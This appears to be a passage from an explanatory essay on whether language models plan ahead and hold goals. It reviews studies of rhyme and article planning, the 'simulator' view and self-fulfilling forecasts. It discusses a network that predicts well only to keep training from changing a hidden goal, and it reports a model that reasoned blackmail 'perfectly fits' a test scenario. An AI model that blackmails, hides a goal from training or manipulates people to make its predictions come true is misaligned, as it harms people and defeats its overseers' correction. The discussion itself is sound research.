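Wu, Morris and Levine call this pre-caching in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024). They contrast it with "breadcrumbs", where the information most useful for the current prediction also happens to help with later ones. For example, a network that identifies "keys" as plural may use that information immediately and again when it reaches the verb.

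To tell the two apart, Wu and colleagues trained some networks by adjusting each position's computation only to improve its own prediction, ignoring its effect on later losses. These "myopic" networks could still read earlier results, but training had not shaped those results to be useful later.

They first used an artificial task where computing ahead clearly helped. A two-layer network received a series of random numbers. It usually had to repeat the current number, but sometimes had to add up sines calculated from each of the previous ten. Such a small network struggled to calculate ten sines at once, so it did better to calculate each one as its number arrived. The ordinary network did this even when only 1% of positions required the sum and each sine had a 90% chance of never being needed. On the researchers' scale, its loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26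 for always answering zero.

The difference was much smaller for ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained networks from scratch on prediction alone, using the smallest GPT-2 architecture and passages of up to 64 tokens.

| Network | Loss (bits per token) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.73 |
| Myopic training | 4.91 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 7.69 |

Access to earlier tokens lowered the loss by about 3 bits, and the myopic network got 94% of that benefit. Another network was trained to make only the current prediction, using the ordinary network's earlier results. It didn't have to prepare for later tokens, yet its loss was only 0.03 bits lower than the ordinary network's. So helping with later tokens made the ordinary network only slightly less accurate on current ones.

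Pre-caching mattered more in larger models when Wu and colleagues tested Pythia base models of up to 2.8 billion weights. But they started from models that had already been trained the ordinary way, so some of the difference may reflect how hard it was for larger models to adapt to myopic training. The passages were also too short to reveal planning over several pages.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

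A network can prepare information for later without planning. For example, a network that continues the series 0, 2, 4, 6 may contain information about numbers several steps ahead. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) therefore sets two conditions for planning. A representation of a later word must cause the network to produce that word, and must also cause it to choose earlier words that prepare for that word.

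In the best-known example, from 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Its internal activity already represented "rabbit" at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed along with the rhyme, which suggests that the model had been choosing words to lead up to "rabbit".

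Claude 3.5 Haiku is post-trained, so this result can't show what prediction alone produces. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) add that the evidence consisted of a few examples from a model that outsiders can't examine. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, including base and instruction-tuned versions of all but one.

The researchers used a simple method to change a planned rhyme. They averaged a model's internal activity at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added the difference to its activity at the end of a new line. This shifted the rhyme in the next line. In one case, Gemma2 9B would have followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

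Maar and colleagues also tested whether the middle of the second line prepared for the rhyme. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. The word it had to rhyme with was gone, but every model still produced the right rhyme more often than chance. The base models therefore showed signs of planning too, though instruction-tuned versions generally rhymed better and scored higher on the planning measures.

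Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models. Changing the rhyme sound that the larger models represented at the end of the first line switched the rhyme in the second about 40% of the time. But the new words in the middle of the second line did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. The models usually began the second line with little planning and retrieved the rhyme sound near its end. In a few couplets, the largest model seemed to plan a short phrase, such as "in the night".

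These results partly conflict, but both studies suggest that planning mostly affects the last few words. In Gemma2 9B, the two attention heads that contributed most to carrying the rhyme forward usually affected the model's predictions only towards the end of the line.

Hanna and Ameisen found clearer planning one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a predictor has to choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches the noun. Suppose people would write "accountant" 70% of the time, "bookkeeper" 20%, and "auditor" and "treasurer" 5% each. The correct probability of "an" is then 75%, the combined probability of "accountant" and "auditor". To get this right, the predictor has to estimate which noun the writer will use.

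Qwen-3 models with up to 1.7 billion weights always chose "a", while the 14-billion-weight model chose "an" correctly over 80% of the time. Removing the internal features that represented the coming noun made the models less likely to choose "an". These tests used instruction-tuned models, but in a direct comparison, base models of 1.7 billion weights or more were slightly better at choosing "an". Tuned models were much better at a similar arithmetic task.

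*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for computer programs. It compares base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and finds that both plan on some tasks and improvise on others, with no clear rule for which. They sometimes plan towards a wrong answer. The paper concludes that instruction tuning refines planning but doesn't create it.

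Not all of the base models in these comparisons are pure predictors. Google trained Gemma-2-2B partly to match a larger model's predictions, and Meta did the same with its small Llama 3.2 models. The networks that Wu and colleagues trained from scratch provide cleaner evidence that networks compute ahead, but not that they choose words to reach a planned word.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest why planning develops slowly. Suppose a network that ignores the coming noun gives "an" a probability of 20% when the correct figure is 75%. Its average loss at that token is about 1 bit higher than necessary. But the training text then supplies the correct article, so the mistake affects only that token, and the network can predict the noun as well as if it had planned. A model writing its own text would have to continue from the wrong article.

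### Predictors as simulators

A network could plan a rhyme, or follow a burglar's plan, without having aims of its own. The pseudonymous researcher janus developed this view in the 2022 essay *Simulators*, which compares a predictor to the laws of physics. The same laws govern people with opposing goals and rocks, which have no goals. Similarly, one network can continue a text as a smuggler or as the customs officer trying to catch him, and any goals that appear belong to these characters.

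The characters last only as long as the text supports them. If the scene changes, the network will replace the smuggler with whoever comes next. It will also write the smuggler's failure if that fits the story, since ambitious villains in fiction often make a fatal mistake. The essay proposes that a predictive model can simulate agents with any goals and any level of competence up to the model's own.

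Human text is also a poor record of any single goal. Its writers disagree, act irrationally and change their minds, and many tokens, such as the year in a date, don't advance anyone's aims. Prediction loss rewards a model for matching how often each token follows a given context, and a system pursuing an outcome would have no general reason to choose its actions in those proportions.

The comparison with physics describes the behaviour that perfect prediction requires well, but it explains less about how a network produces that behaviour. Unlike physical laws, a finite network has to infer who is writing and select what to compute within a limited number of steps. janus also applies the simulator view only to a network that has actually learned the task its training objective measures, so the comparison doesn't establish whether training might also give the network a hidden goal.

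Even if the simulator view is right and the network has no goals of its own, its characters can still cause harm. If someone connects the predictor to software that carries out its instructions, a character's plan can have real effects.

### The actress behind the characters

Yudkowsky compares a predictor to an actress. Her performance may tell us little about how she thinks, and she could have aims that never appear in the role.

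*Simulators* argues against the idea that the network is an agent that values playing its roles accurately. We would expect such an agent to want text to become more predictable, want to improve its own predictions, and resist anyone who tried to stop it from predicting. But the network generates no text during training, so training never rewards it for using its output to bring about any of these things. janus sees no evidence of such an agent and considers it an unnecessary assumption.

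This argument works well against an actress who values accurate prediction, but less well against one who values something else. The comparison with evolution suggests that training for one result can leave a system with different aims. Experiments that edit a network's representation of the writer don't settle the matter either, because an actress could also switch roles if someone changed her instructions.

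### Models as predictors of themselves

The 2026 essay *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* instead describes language models as systems that try to minimise prediction error relative to their own models of the world. When software acts on a model's output, the output changes the world, and the model then receives the result as input. The model's predictions about itself can therefore be partly self-fulfilling.

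The essay defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely because the predictor holds it. If someone's arm moves whenever they believe they will pick up a glass of water, "I will pick up the glass" is an action. A goal is a belief that the predictor considers probable and that depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated". "The sun will rise" isn't a goal, because the sun will rise whatever the predictor does.

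This definition lets a predictor have goals without a reward, but it seems too broad. Someone who expects to miss a train because they pack slowly has a belief that is probable and depends on their own actions, yet missing the train isn't their goal. The definition also excludes goals that seem unlikely at first, such as winning an Olympic medal. The essay acknowledges this problem and suggests that a lasting bias towards some belief could serve as a long-term goal.

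Its main example is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which sometimes recognised that a situation was an artificial test and behaved unethically anyway. In one case, it wrote in its reasoning that blackmail "perfectly fits the scenario". A system whose main goal was to pass the test would have refused, but one continuing the most coherent story might not have.

Gemini is a post-trained model, and the essay itself uses post-training and connected software to explain how a simulator becomes more like an agent. By contrast, a pure predictor's predictions during training don't affect what it reads next.

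### Would a predictor make the world more predictable?

In *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), Abram Demski imagines a company that builds a general prediction machine and has to consider whether the machine's predictions might become self-fulfilling. A forecast can change the outcome if people act on it. A system might then reduce its errors by making events easier to predict.

Suppose everyone trusts a machine's forecast of how likely a bank is to fail. A high forecast makes customers withdraw their money, and a low one reassures them.

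| Forecast of failure | Actual chance of failure after the forecast | Average loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 98% | 98% | 0.14 |

All three forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the extreme ones have a much lower loss. A system that chose forecasts for their effect on its loss would choose one that saved the bank or one that ruined it over one that left the outcome uncertain, and it would have no reason to prefer saving the bank to ruining it.

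Training can teach this strategy only if the system's forecasts affect the events used to score it and training gives the system credit for that effect. A system could also adopt the strategy without being taught if it already had low prediction loss as a goal and understood how its forecasts influenced people. In either case, it would need a way to find forecasts that have the desired effect.

Training on fixed text doesn't meet these conditions. If an article in the training data reports that a bank survived, the word "survived" stays the same whatever probability the network gives it, so the only way to lower the loss is to predict that word better.

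This remains true even if an earlier model influenced the article. Suppose the earlier model's forecast caused a bank run, and a newspaper then reported the bank's failure. A new network trained on the report would learn to expect the word "failed". The training software would treat the word as given and would not reward the forecast that caused the failure.

Developers could accidentally reward models for influencing what people write. If they repeatedly released several models, collected what people wrote in response, and kept the model that best predicted this new text, they might select one that made people's writing more predictable. This could happen even if each model trained only on fixed text, because the choice between models would depend on how they affected people's writing.

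Predictable output alone is not evidence that a model has a strategy of making text easier to predict. When software always picks a base model's most probable token, the model often gets stuck repeating a sentence. This makes the text easier to predict, but a simpler explanation is that once a sentence has appeared several times in a row, another repetition is usually the most likely continuation.

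### Does prediction training remove long-term goals?

A network with a persistent goal would sometimes have to change its output to pursue it. Suppose a network had the goal of getting people to drink more tea. If, in the earlier example, it gave "tea" a probability of 90% instead of the true 70%, and "coffee" and "water" 7% and 3%, its average loss at that point would rise by 0.22 bits. Its prediction would not change the rest of the training text, so nothing would offset this loss. Gradient descent would therefore push the probabilities back toward their true values.

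Pre-caching shows that training can favour giving up accuracy on the current token to do better later, so the stronger version of this argument, in which some people claim that it never does, is wrong. But pre-caching helps a network predict later tokens, whereas the bias towards tea would help only by changing them, which is impossible during training.

The argument doesn't rule out goals that leave the network's predictions unchanged. Like the deceptive system in Steinhardt's thought experiment, a network might predict as well as possible only to keep training from changing its goal, and its loss would not reveal this.

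There are reasons to doubt that prediction training would produce such a network. The network would need a goal that extends beyond a very long training process, and it would need to know that it was in training. Neither this knowledge nor a slightly longer-term goal gives this kind of benefit without the other, so gradient descent has no obvious series of small improvements that leads to both. Most web text also gives a network no reason to work out that it is a neural network in training.

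People who take the possibility seriously can reply that the parts may develop for other reasons. Recent web text contains a lot about how companies train language models, so learning those facts would help a predictor, though it could learn them without recognising that they apply to itself. Representing long-term goals would also help, because many people and characters have them. And gradient descent sometimes finds combinations whose parts are useless alone, as it did in Michaud and colleagues' parity tasks.

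Another reply is that one general goal, together with the reasoning that good prediction serves it, might be simpler to learn than a system built only to predict. The inductive bias of training might then favour the goal. But a network with this goal would still need all the knowledge and skills that prediction requires, and would also have to do the extra reasoning that Carlsmith pointed out.

Base models' outputs provide a little evidence about whether they have goals. If a goal regularly affected a model's predictions, its probabilities should differ from the frequencies in human text in a consistent direction. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that simple corrections barely improved the predictions of 45 base models, which counts against a large and simple bias. This test couldn't detect a goal that affected only a few kinds of text, or one that had no effect during training.

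Prediction training therefore gives us little reason to expect a model to have a goal that persists across texts. If such a goal distorted the model's predictions, training should weaken it. We can be much less sure that training would weaken a goal that doesn't distort them.

### What post-training changes

In reinforcement learning, a poor first step stays in the context and can ruin the whole answer, so choosing a less likely token now can lead to a higher reward later. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this puts more pressure on a model to plan than next-token training does. In Steinhardt's terms, reinforcement learning extends the model's horizon from one token to a whole reply. The horizon is longer still if developers reward the model for completing a task with many steps.

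Developers can produce some of this effect without changing the loss formula. Steinhardt describes methods in which a model writes several solutions to a problem and developers train it further on those that reach the right answer. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but the developers have chosen the training text by the result it leads to.

Post-training also teaches a model to play the same assistant in nearly every conversation. In a pure predictor, a character's goals disappear when the text moves on to someone else, but an assistant's goals can reappear in each new conversation, even if the underlying network has no goals apart from the character's.
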